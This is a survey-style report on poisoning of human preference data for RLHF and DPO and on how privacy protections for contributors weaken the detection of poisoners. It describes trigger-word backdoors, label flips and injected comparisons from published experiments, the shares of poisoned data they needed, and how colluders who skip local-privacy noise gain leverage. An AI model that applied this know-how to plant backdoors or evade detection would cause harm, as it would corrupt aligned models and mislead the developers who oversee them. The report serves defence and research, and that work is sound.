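# How privacy protections for human feedback can hide the poisoning of alignment training

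## How preference data is collected, attacked and kept private

Preference data show which of two or more answers from a language model a person judged better. Developers use them late in training, when a model already writes fluently, to steer it towards answers that people find helpful, honest and harmless. Contributors include paid annotators, volunteers on public voting sites and ordinary users who click a thumb icon under a reply.

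A contributor's choices can reveal opinions or personal circumstances, so researchers and companies have developed ways to hide who judged what. But a contributor can also choose dishonestly to change how the trained model behaves. This is called poisoning, and to detect it, a developer needs much of the information that the privacy protection hides. How serious this conflict is depends on the details of the data and the protection, which are easiest to understand by following a single label from the screen to the trained model.

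### From the click to the trained model

A label usually starts with two answers to the same prompt, shown side by side. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces one of the earliest such interfaces, from Anthropic, in which an annotator talks with the model and picks the better of two replies. It also shows a pair of answers that ChatGPT offered to the book's author. The two were very close in content, which illustrates how noisy this kind of data can be. Consumer products more often ask for a thumbs up or down on one answer. Because these ratings don't compare two answers, they need a further step before they fit the formulas below.

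*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected preference data for InstructGPT, an old but clear example. The company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI and chose them with a screening test. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so ranking nine answers gave 36 comparisons. The 33,000 prompts for this stage came partly from OpenAI's customers and partly from the contractors. Preference data is still used, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists it among the text for reinforcement learning.

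To turn choices into something a computer can optimise, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer to a prompt x has a hidden score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

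Nobody observes the scores, so developers estimate them by training a reward model, usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. They train it to make the observed choices as probable as possible by minimising −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) for each pair. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains the language model itself to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this step.

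Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their argument starts from the same objective, reward minus a penalty of strength β for drift. The best possible model under that objective has a known form: its probability for an answer is the starting model's probability times exp(r/β), divided by a constant that depends only on the prompt. Turned around, this expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities:

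r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on x.

Here π is the model in training and π_ref the starting model. Since Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, the last term cancels, and what remains is a loss that the developer can minimise directly on the language model:

−log σ(β log[π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)] − β log[π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)]).

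This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), has become standard. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) note in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* that OpenAI's fine-tuning service supports it for the GPT-4.1 series.

With both losses, a pair pulls harder on the model the more wrongly the current scores rank it. Suppose the scores already favour the better answer by a gap of 2. An honest label on that pair pulls with weight 0.12, because there is little left to learn, while a false label pulls in the opposite direction with weight 0.88. The false label therefore has about seven times the effect of the honest one, at least until the scores shift.

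### Flipped labels, injected comparisons and the people behind them

The simplest way to poison preference data is to reverse labels without changing the text. In *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) model an adversary who reads a dataset of n comparisons and then chooses the labels of at most αn of them, with α no larger than one half. This is a strong adversary, since a real annotator rarely sees other people's records, and results that hold against it also hold against weaker ones.

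An attacker who injects comparisons controls the prompt, the answers or both, as well as the label. Such an attacker can, for instance, put a rare phrase into every injected prompt and mark the harmful answer as the better one. The aim is to create a backdoor, meaning bad behaviour that appears only when the chosen trigger is present. The interface largely determines which attack a contributor can carry out. An annotator who receives finished pairs can only flip labels. Someone who converses with the model and picks between its replies, or who rates a chat, also chooses the prompt, though not the answers.

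Contributors can give false labels by accident as well as on purpose. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a user who accidentally marks a recommendation as irrelevant, and treats such noise as a mild form of poisoning. Careless mistakes point in no particular direction and partly cancel out over many records. A malicious contributor chooses false labels, perhaps only a few, whose effects reinforce each other. Coordinated contributors pursue the same aim through many accounts, each of which may look ordinary. Sometimes one party runs all of the accounts, which is called a Sybil attack.

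Older annotation projects checked mainly for carelessness. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers first worked through a shared set of examples, with immediate feedback on some of them. The researchers later measured how often labellers agreed with one another and, by occasionally doing the task themselves, how often each labeller agreed with them. Agreement is an imprecise check, however, because honest people often disagree. InstructGPT's trained contractors agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time.

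If a contributor judges like everyone else but secretly reverses 5% of their labels, spread evenly, their agreement with others drops from 72.6% to about 70.3%. By a rough calculation, a defender would need around 1,600 comparisons from that contributor for the gap to reach twice the sampling error, and would need to know that they all came from the same person. Ten accounts with a few hundred labels each could do more damage while each stayed below that threshold, though their similarity to each other might expose them.

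### Why contributors need protection

A preference label is a single bit recording which of two texts a person preferred, and it becomes sensitive when the texts are. Jiang and colleagues point out that choices on political or ethical prompts may expose a person's stance, beliefs or group membership, which could lead to harassment or discrimination at work. The risk is higher, they say, in healthcare, finance and legal advice. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of investment advisers who rate a model's recommendations and so reveal their strategies and appetite for risk. Both papers present these as scenarios, though they are plausible.

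Product feedback exposes much more than the label. A user who rates an answer about a diagnosis also shares their questions about it. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumbs up or down allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar practice, in which the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years.

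*Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an outsider could get preference data back out of a trained model. It used membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. The attacker already has a prompt with its preferred and rejected answers. For each answer, the attacker divides the trained model's probability by a reference model's, then subtracts the rejected answer's ratio from the preferred one's. A large difference suggests that training made the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

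The attack's success varied sharply with the training method. On question-and-answer pairs from Stack Exchange, it scored 0.93 against a Mistral-7B model trained with DPO and 0.52 against one trained with PPO, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On film reviews, an easier task that the model had nearly mastered beforehand, it scored 0.56 against DPO and 0.51 against PPO. The attack probably did worse against PPO because PPO never trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. The models were small and open, and the attacker needed their exact probabilities, so 0.93 is closer to an upper bound than to the typical risk.

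The attack also identifies records rather than people, so it exposes a person only when the attacker knows or can guess who judged that comparison, as might happen with a small panel of specialists. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) examines whether an attacker can tell if any of a given person's data was used to train a model. It describes privacy guarantees that cover all of a person's data as the strongest protection, though they reduce the model's performance.

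### Noise, aggregation and anonymity

The formal standard for protection by noise is differential privacy. Take a randomised training procedure M and two neighbouring datasets D and D′, which differ in one protected unit. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The privacy budget is ε. Changing the protected unit can make an outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely at ε = 0.1, 2.7 times at ε = 1, and almost 3,000 times at ε = 8. δ is a small extra allowance, often zero for methods that work on single labels. Limiting how much one unit can change the result also limits what a poisoner who controls that unit can achieve. This protection weakens quickly as the poisoner controls more units.

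What differential privacy hides depends on the unit it protects, which is ordinarily a whole record, with prompt, answers and label together. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) uses a narrower, label-level definition, in which neighbouring datasets differ in one label and the text is public. This suits annotation projects that draw prompts from existing collections, but it is a poor fit for thumbs feedback, where the conversation may be the most private part. Label-level privacy does help defenders, because they can still read the text.

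User-level privacy protects everything from one person as a single unit. It is used because record-level privacy gives weaker protection to people who contribute more, as *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) points out. If each record has a budget of 0.1, a person with 100 records has a combined budget of 10. Zhang and colleagues combine this approach with label privacy to get user-level label privacy, which covers all of one person's labels but none of the text.

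Where the noise is added also matters. Under central privacy, contributors give their true labels to a trusted party, which adds noise during training or before it releases a result. For example, *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) adds noise only while training the reward model, then derives the final language model from that reward model. The privacy guarantee also covers the language model, because later computation on a private output can't weaken the guarantee unless it uses the raw data again.

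Local privacy assumes no trusted party, so each label passes through a randomiser R before it leaves the contributor. For any two possible labels y and y′ and any set of outputs S, R satisfies Pr[R(y) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[R(y′) ∈ S] + δ. The usual randomiser for a yes-or-no label is randomised response, which keeps the true label with probability exp(ε)/(1 + exp(ε)) and otherwise flips it. The probability of keeping the true label is 95% at ε = 3, 73% at ε = 1 and 52.5% at ε = 0.1.

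Trainers can correct for a known flipping rate on average, but they need more data. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that with a hundred times as many labels, the extra error from local privacy falls by a factor of ten, and the extra error from central privacy by a factor of a hundred. Avent and colleagues list deployments of local noise at Google, Apple, Microsoft and Snap, all of which draw on very large numbers of users.

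Randomised response works poorly for the user-level guarantee. To protect a person with 100 labels at a total ε of 1, each label gets a budget of 0.01, and the chance that it is true falls to 50.25%. Zhang and colleagues show that under this scheme their error bound rises as each person gives more labels, although more data should lower it. Their own method works centrally. It averages the training signal from each person, removes outliers and adds noise to what is left. The trainer must therefore know which labels belong together, so a person can have strong privacy from the outside world while the trainer can link all their labels. The method also needs many users. Studies of user-level privacy commonly use on the order of 100,000, according to *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, far more than a pool of 40 contractors.

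Secure aggregation is a cryptographic technique that gives a server the sum of many contributions without revealing any single one. For preference data, this could be the number of people who favoured each answer, or the sum of model updates that users' devices compute from their own labels. The second arrangement is a form of federated learning, in which data stays on the device, and most research on secure aggregation comes from that field. Avent and colleagues conclude that protecting identity "can be at odds with detecting adversarial participants", because many defences inspect individual updates. Their survey is about updates that contain very many numbers, which give a defender a lot to inspect. A single preference label holds far less evidence, so the main thing a defender of preference data loses through aggregation is the ability to compare and group labels by person.

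The large consumer services describe protecting feedback through anonymity, which removes the user's name but leaves the contribution readable. Anthropic cuts the link between feedback and the user's ID before using it, and does not combine the feedback with the user's other conversations. Google stores reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the account, according to the questions and answers that accompany its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. OpenAI says more generally that it takes steps to reduce personal information in training datasets. An analyst who receives feedback without the account can read a suspicious conversation in full but cannot look up what else the same person rated. A company could still check for abuse while the feedback is linked to the account.

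Records from the same person can stay linked after names are removed. With a lasting pseudonym, a defender would see that one unknown person sent 300 labels, but the 300 labels together might reveal who that person was. Routine data preparation also depends on linking records by user. For InstructGPT, OpenAI accepted at most 200 prompts per user ID and kept each user's data out of the test set if any of it was in the training set.

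### What a defender can still see

In the table below, the defender is whoever assembles the training set. Noise means randomised response on labels, applied honestly by everyone; aggregation means the server sees only totals; and anonymity means no pseudonym lasts from one contribution to the next. Central noise has no column because the trusted party holds the raw records and keeps every signal. Real systems often combine protections. In the shuffling design that Avent and colleagues describe, each device adds some noise and an intermediary then strips identities and mixes the reports, so the losses in the noise and anonymity columns both apply.

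Randomised response can make collusion much harder to detect. Two colluding contributors who always give the same label agree 100% of the time, against roughly 73% for two honest ones. After randomised response at ε = 1, these figures fall to 61% and 55%, so a defender needs many more comparisons labelled by both contributors to see the difference.

| Defender's signal | Noise on labels | Aggregation under encryption | Anonymity |
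|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the comparison | Text survives; any single label may be false | Lost | Survives |
| Agreement with others | Weakened; takes many more labels to measure | Lost for individuals; the overall split survives | Survives label by label, but not as a rate per person |
| One contributor's history | Weakened; almost lost if one budget covers all of a person's labels | Lost | Lost; a lasting pseudonym would restore it |
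| Similarity between contributors | Strongly weakened | Lost | Mostly lost; near-identical records still stand out |
| Account and timing data | Survives | Partly survives: the server can see who takes part and when, but not what each person sent | Account data lost; timing survives if the system keeps timestamps |

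## Experiments on poisoned preference data and what detection needs to see

Since 2023, researchers have poisoned preference datasets in controlled experiments to find out how much false data an attacker needs. The amount ranges from 0.3% of the comparisons to more than 10%, depending on the attacker's aim and the training method. Many of these attacks are hard to find by reading the comparisons. A defender who knows which labels came from the same contributor has a better chance of finding them, but anonymity and aggregation remove that information.

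### How much false data changes a model

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated an annotator who both writes prompts and judges the answers. They took about 42,500 comparisons from Anthropic's public data on harmlessness, added a secret word to some prompts and reversed the labels on those comparisons. They then trained reward models based on Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. A reward model trained on clean data scored the safer answer higher in about 75% of test pairs. After training with 212 poisoned comparisons, 0.5% of the data, this fell to 44% when the secret word was present, so the model scored the harmful answer higher in most pairs. Without the secret word, accuracy held up even when 10% of the data was poisoned, so a developer running the usual tests would not have noticed the poisoning.

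Getting the backdoor into the finished language model was harder and required poisoning about 5% of the data. During reinforcement learning the reward model scores new answers, so the attacker no longer controls the labels. A smaller share was enough when Rando and Tramèr trained for longer or limited the attack to one topic, such as murder.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, studied an annotator who can only flip labels and wants the model to write longer answers, which cost more for customers who pay by length. They flipped 5% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and trained LLaMA-7B with PPO. The poisoned model wrote a longer answer than the clean one on 73.1% of prompts, compared with 57.1% when they chose the flips roughly at random. The reward model's accuracy on safety fell by only one percentage point, but the share of harmful answers rose from 7.4%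 to 9.9%.

An attacker who can inject whole comparisons can also promote opinions. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues tried to make a model praise or criticise six targets, including Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees. The injected pairs made up 1% of Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit votes, and 4.6% of Anthropic's helpfulness data. Both models were FLAN-T5 models, the reward model with 3 billion parameters and the language model with 11 billion. In each round of training, the language model wrote 32 answers per prompt and learned from the one the reward model scored highest.

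After three rounds, 18 of the 24 attacks had succeeded. An attack counted as a success if at least 10% of answers expressed the desired view and the share was rising. Praise was much easier to plant than criticism. In 10 of the 12 attempts at praise, at least 95% of answers mentioned the target favourably, even when the prompt was unrelated. Testers would easily notice this, so a real attacker would probably aim for a weaker effect.

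In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) poisoned the smallest share of data among these experiments. They flipped 0.3% of the labels, or roughly 90, in a 30,000-pair version of PKU-SafeRLHF. This made a LLaMA-7B reward model promote the answer it had originally scored lowest, or demote the one it had scored highest, with 100% success. The dataset made the attack easier because the same prompts and answers recur in many comparisons, so several flipped labels can affect the same target. The researchers were also able to do only one run. In simulated robot control, flipping 10% of the labels succeeded only about half the time in some cases.

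DPO is more vulnerable to poisoning than PPO because it trains the language model directly on the poisoned pairs. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, using the same Anthropic data as Rando and Tramèr. They needed to poison 0.5% of the data, compared with the 3–4% they cite from earlier work. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned Llama 2's answers at 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5, about the same as after flipping 4% of the labels at random.

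That result took five passes over the data; after two, the rating was only 2.09. The attacker also needed a model trained on the clean data to choose the most influential comparisons, which differed between models. An ordinary annotator would have neither that model nor the clean data. Attacks without a trigger required changing far more of the data. Flipping a carefully chosen 25% of the labels had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random.

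Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found the same gap between DPO and PPO with newer models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. The attack on DPO fully succeeded when 2% of the preference pairs were poisoned, while the attack on PPO had almost no effect even with 5% of the reward model's data poisoned. They also poisoned the example answers that developers use for fine-tuning before preference training. With 0.5% of the refusal examples poisoned, about 23 of 4,500, the attack on DPO came close to full success with no more than 1% of the pairs poisoned. Under PPO, poisoning either the fine-tuning data or the reward model's data alone had little effect, but poisoning both activated the backdoor. A team that tests each dataset separately could therefore wrongly conclude that both are harmless.

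Some attacks are much less efficient. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the DPO pairs favoured answers with a negative view of AI. The attack succeeded on 30% of test prompts for a Pythia model and 7% for a Qwen model, although both had learned to prefer the poisoned answer in nearly all the training pairs. This may be because DPO teaches a model to rank one answer above another, which doesn't necessarily make the model likely to write the higher-ranked answer.

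| Study | Model and training | Dataset | Share poisoned | Effect | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Llama 2, PPO | Anthropic harmlessness | 0.5%; about 5% | Backdoor in the reward model; backdoor in the language model | Accuracy without the trigger unchanged |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, PPO | PKU-SafeRLHF | 5% | Longer answers on 73.1% of prompts | Safety accuracy down one point |
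| Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5, best of 32 answers | Reddit votes; Anthropic helpfulness | 1%; 4.6% | 18 of 24 attacks succeeded | Poisoned answers closely resemble clean ones |
| Wu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B reward model | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.3% | Chosen answer promoted or demoted, 100% success | Three automatic defences failed |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, DPO | Anthropic harmlessness | 0.5% | About as harmful as 4% random flips | Main experiments measured attack strength |
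| Sanderson and colleagues | Llama 3 and Qwen3, DPO or PPO | Anthropic harmlessness | 2% for DPO; 5% for PPO | Full success; almost none | Testing stages separately hides the combined attack |
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | Pythia and Qwen, DPO | Anthropic preference data | 10% | 30% and 7% success | Benchmark score still improved |

Very few annotators can produce these shares of the data. Wu and colleagues point out that only 70 annotators produced the 330,000 question-and-answer pairs in the full PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, so four of them could poison nearly 6%. That is enough labels for most of the attacks in the table, though the four could poison only comparisons they had labeled themselves and could not select the most influential ones from the whole dataset.

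### Why a few well-chosen flips go so far

Training theory helps explain the difference between random and chosen flips. An honest label and a false label on the same pair pull in opposite directions, and the sizes of the two pulls always add up to one (0.12 and 0.88 in the earlier example). Flipping a label therefore changes the total pull by the same amount at every stage of training.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, use this fact to analyse DPO for log-linear models. In these simplified models, a fixed list of numbers ψ(x, y) describes each answer, and training adjusts only the weight on each number. Flipping a comparison in which A beat B shifts the gradient, the direction in which training moves the model, by

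β[ψ(x, A) − ψ(x, B)].

The attacker must then find a small set of comparisons whose shifts add up to the change the attack requires. Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard in general, but the researchers give two methods that work under certain conditions. They also prove that if each ψ has length at most 1, an attack that needs a total gradient shift of length G requires at least G/(2β) flips, because one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β.

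Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a smaller β made real models easier to poison, although the formula might suggest that it makes them safer. A smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point, and G itself changes with β. In a full language model, the effect of a flip also varies during training, so the minimum doesn't apply directly.

### Why reading the comparisons often fails

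A preference label can't be checked against a correct answer. Wu and colleagues conclude that even manual screening can't reliably find poisoned labels, because any given label may just reflect an unusual preference.

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, as one would expect if each departed from a shared view on 16% of comparisons. At that rate, a rough estimate is that 6,800 honest labels in a dataset of 42,500 would go against the shared view. Rando and Tramèr's smallest attack used 212 poisoned labels. A reviewer who removed every label that looked wrong would discard around 32 honest labels for each poisoned one.

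Ordinary quality control faces the same difficulty, according to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025). Developers can mix in questions with known answers, an established check listed in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025). This can catch people who click at random, but a poisoner can answer the obvious questions correctly and lie only on the ones that serve the attack.

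Reading the data does help against crude backdoors. Wang and colleagues also tried an ordinary trigger, questions that begin with "How", because they considered a strange word like the one Rando and Tramèr used easy to spot. The poisoned model gave longer answers than the clean one to about 70% of these questions and to 54% of other prompts.

Baumgärtner and colleagues compared their poisoned answers with the originals by meaning and shared wording. The two were so similar that the researchers judged anomaly detection and clustering unlikely to filter out the poison. They based this judgment on similarity scores rather than on tests of a detector, and their data may be more useful to a defender than they suggest. Word frequencies differed two to three times as much between poisoned and preferred answers as between preferred and rejected ones. Each attack also added at least 2,000 comparisons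 that all mentioned the same target, which a simple count of names might reveal.

Wu and colleagues tested automatic defences against their attack on LLaMA-7B. One removed comparisons whose text looked statistically unusual. Another trained a model, removed the comparisons it fitted worst and trained again. Neither made a significant difference. The first defence's failure is unsurprising, because flipping a label doesn't change the text.

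### Defences that need only the data

Some defences try to limit the damage without finding the attacker. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest using a trusted source for the reward model's data, or at least different sources for the reward model and the initial fine-tuning. They tested this by having a clean reward model choose among the poisoned language model's answers. It initially selected few answers with the planted opinions, but it did select them once most of the available answers contained them. Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoning PPO required poisoning both stages, which also supports using separate sources. Separation helps less if the same attacker contributes to both.

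Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, identified 32 features related to safety inside reward models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into features that people can often interpret. They then scored each comparison by how much safer the chosen answer appeared than the rejected one, based on these features. Removing the lowest-scoring comparisons improved reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on safety tests. Flipping the labels on the highest-scoring ones damaged safety with little effect on ordinary chat, so the scores could help attackers as well as defenders. A safety score would also miss an attack with another aim, such as promoting a brand.

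The most direct defence against label flips is in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), also by Yang, Xu and Lai. It gives each comparison the score

s = β‖ψ(x, A) − ψ(x, B)‖,

which is the largest change that flipping its label could cause. The score is the same whichever answer won, so an attacker who only flips labels can't alter it. The developer then removes the K comparisons with the highest scores, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips to guard against. A softer version keeps these comparisons but reduces their weight.

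For a dataset of N comparisons, the researchers prove that the gradient differs from that of clean DPO by at most

4βK/N + Kδ/(N − K),

where δ is the highest score left after trimming. The first term is the cost of discarding data, and the second is the most that K surviving flips could still do. This holds whichever labels the attacker chose. In experiments on three preference datasets, trimming helped most when the flips were concentrated on high-scoring comparisons.

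The first drawback applies even when there is no attack, and the developer must guess K in advance. The method also discards the comparisons whose answers differ most, which may be the most informative. The proof covers log-linear models, and the researchers have run only preliminary tests on small nonlinear ones. Still, the method needs no information about contributors, so a developer could use it on fully anonymous feedback.

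### What linked labels make possible

When a defender knows which labels came from the same contributor, judgements that look unremarkable one at a time can form a pattern. The standard way to analyse such patterns is a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It assumes that each item has a true label y and describes each annotator m by a table of probabilities,

H_m[k, c] = Pr(m answers k | the true label is c).

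For a choice between two answers, each annotator has two accuracy rates, one for when the first answer is better and one for when the second is. The model also assumes that these rates stay constant and that, given the true label, annotators make mistakes independently of one another.

If annotators make errors independently, a developer can measure their reliability without knowing any true labels. Suppose three annotators are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, whichever answer is better. The first two then agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of comparisons, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. If everyone is right more than half the time, only one set of accuracies fits these three figures, so the developer can calculate each annotator's accuracy from the agreement rates and give reliable annotators more weight. In this simple case the appropriate weight is log[p/(1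 − p)], where p is the annotator's accuracy, so someone who is right 90% of the time counts about five times as much as someone right 60% of the time.

Colluding annotators break the independence assumption because they make the same mistakes. Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, turn this into a detection method for items with K possible labels, where K is now 2 for a pairwise preference:

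1. For every pair of annotators, calculate how often they agree on items that both have labelled, and put the results in a table.
2. Separate the regular structure in this table from isolated irregularities. Under the Dawid-Skene model, the agreement between honest annotators m and m′ is the trace of H_m diag(π) H_m′ᵀ, where π contains the frequencies of the true labels. At most K² numbers per annotator therefore explain all agreement among honest people, which means four numbers for preferences.
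3. Divide the annotators into two groups by checking whose agreement patterns can be written as combinations of one another's.
4. Decide which group is honest, either by assuming that most annotators are or by finding the group that contains one annotator known to be trustworthy.
5. Merge the suspects' answers into a single vote for each item and combine it with the honest annotators' labels.

The method requires more than K² honest annotators, so at least five for preferences, and they must do better than chance. It also assumes that the attackers don't see the honest annotators' answers. With one trusted annotator, it can in principle work even when attackers are the majority.

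Traganitis and Giannakis tested the method on simulated data with 60 annotators, three possible labels and 5,000 items, of which each annotator labelled about a fifth. When the attackers gave the same wrong answer on half of the items and the correct answer on the rest, the method identified them almost perfectly. It did worse against attackers who imitated honest mistakes on the remaining items. When these attackers made up 30% of the annotators and corrupted only a small share of the items, the method put all the annotators in one group and missed the attack.

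The same limit appears in a rough calculation for preference data. Two colluders who gave the same false answer on 10% of comparisons, and otherwise judged like InstructGPT's contractors, would agree with each other 76% of the time, compared with the 63% expected from their agreement with everyone else. Both would need to label about 60 of the same comparisons for this gap to reach twice the sampling error, or about 4,000 if they lied on only 1% of comparisons. If four of 70 equally active annotators wanted to poison 0.5% of a dataset, they would have to lie on about 9% of their labels, so this kind of analysis could detect them.

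That analysis works only when several people judge the same comparison, and preference datasets often lack this overlap. In the Anthropic data that Rando and Tramèr poisoned, a single annotator wrote each prompt and ranked the answers. Ratings of private conversations have no natural overlap. A developer could instead compare each contributor's labels with the predictions of a reward model trained on everyone else's. This also requires knowing which labels came from the same contributor, and it would detect unusual judgements less directly than comparing them with other people's judgements of the same answers.

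### When honest people look like a conspiracy

Honest annotators can also share mistakes or values that differ from the majority's. If a group of religious or politically minded annotators consistently prefers certain answers, their agreement can look like collusion. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis still to be tested, that working conditions may also shift many raters' labels systematically. If so, labels from a tired team could look like a coordinated attack.

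Removing contributors can also change what the model learns about values. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) analyzed two preference datasets and filtered out the annotators whose answers were most inconsistent. This changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers regard much of the removed data as noise, so the new verdicts may well be better, but the result shows that whoever sets a contributor filter can change a substantial share of the verdicts.

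According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic did not filter workers by agreement when it collected its 2022 preference data, because it valued diverse data. It banned only a small number of workers whose work was very poor. Even a ban like this requires knowing that the bad labels came from the same person.

### Linking labels without names

The Dawid-Skene model and the detection method don't use names, email addresses or any other personal details in their calculations. Traganitis and Giannakis identify annotators only by number. It is enough to know which labels came from the same contributor, such as the 300 given by contributor 17. Being able to group labels this way is called linkability, and a lasting pseudonym provides it, with the loss of privacy described earlier.

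A contributor's identity matters more after detection than during it. Removing a flagged contributor achieves little if the attacker can return under a new contributor number or already has several. To prevent this, a defender needs to limit accounts per person, which some anonymous reputation designs try to do without revealing names.

Dividing the work among annotators involves a similar trade-off. Wu and colleagues recommend using many annotators who each label a small part of the data, and taking a majority vote among several people for each comparison. This limits what a few malicious annotators can do, but it also leaves a shorter labelling history for each annotator. The repeated judgements partly make up for this, because agreement-based detection needs annotators who have labelled the same comparisons.

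### The missing test with privacy protections

None of these experiments measured how protecting contributors' privacy affects the detection of poisoned preferences. In the attack studies, the trainer receives the labels as submitted, and Traganitis and Giannakis assume that the analyst sees every annotator's actual answers. The case for a conflict between privacy and detection therefore combines two separate findings, that small attacks can work and that the methods for finding colluders use information that privacy protections weaken or remove.

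The one partial exception is ALIBI, a defence that Wu and colleagues tested. It is a training method that combines differential privacy for labels with a Bayesian correction, and they used it to weaken the attack rather than to protect annotators. ALIBI was entirely ineffective against the attack on LLaMA-7B, even with only 0.3% of the labels flipped. On product recommendations with 10% of labels poisoned, it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 60% when the attacker promoted an item and to about 40% when the attacker demoted one. Privacy noise can thus weaken some poisoning attacks, but the experiment doesn't show whether the same noise would have hidden the attackers from someone looking for them.

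The earlier example suggests how large that second effect could be. The two colluders who lied on 10% of comparisons were detectable after about 60 shared labels. If everyone, including the colluders, applied randomised response at ε = 1, the gap between their actual and expected agreement would shrink from 13 percentage points to less than 3. A defender would then need about 1,400 shared labels to detect it.

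## Theory of noisy labels and how local privacy helps manipulators

Randomised response makes colluding contributors harder to find and can also make each of them more powerful. To correct for the noise, a server has to magnify the differences in the labels, which also magnifies the effect of dishonest labels. Contributors who skip the noise therefore gain influence, and they gain more when the privacy is stronger. Researchers have proved this for simple surveys. For RLHF and DPO, the evidence so far is a set of error bounds and a small experiment, which suggest the same effect.

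### How the server corrects for the noise

Suppose that a share f of contributors prefers answer A, and that each label stays true with probability p = exp(ε)/(1 + exp(ε)). On average, the server receives "A" from a share

g = pf + (1 − p)(1 − f) = ½ + (2p − 1)(f − ½).

The noise pulls the result towards an even split. To undo this, the server multiplies the distance between g and ½ by

c(ε) = 1/(2p − 1) = (exp(ε) + 1)/(exp(ε) − 1).

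This correction factor, c(ε), is about 1.1 at ε = 3, 2.2 at ε = 1, 4.1 at ε = 0.5 and 20 at ε = 0.1. The corrected estimate is right on average, but when opinion is close to evenly split, its random error is c(ε) times as large as it would be without privacy.

A dishonest contributor can lie about the label and then apply the noise honestly, or can skip the noise and always send the label that serves the attack. Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa (2021), in *Preventing Output-Manipulation in Local Differential Privacy using Verifiable Randomization Mechanism*, call the first "input manipulation" and the second "output manipulation". They think it unrealistic to assume that attackers will apply the noise, because attackers control the devices that add it.

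In a hypothetical group of 10,000 contributors, 200 collude to vote for answer A, the other 9,800 split evenly between A and a second answer, and ε is 0.5. Without privacy, A gets 4,900 honest votes and 200 from the colluders, which raises its share from 50% to 51%.

| Situation | Shift in A's share | Standard error | Shift in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.010 | 0.005 | 2 |
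| Everyone applies the noise | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.5 |
| Colluders skip the noise | 0.041 | 0.020 | 2 |

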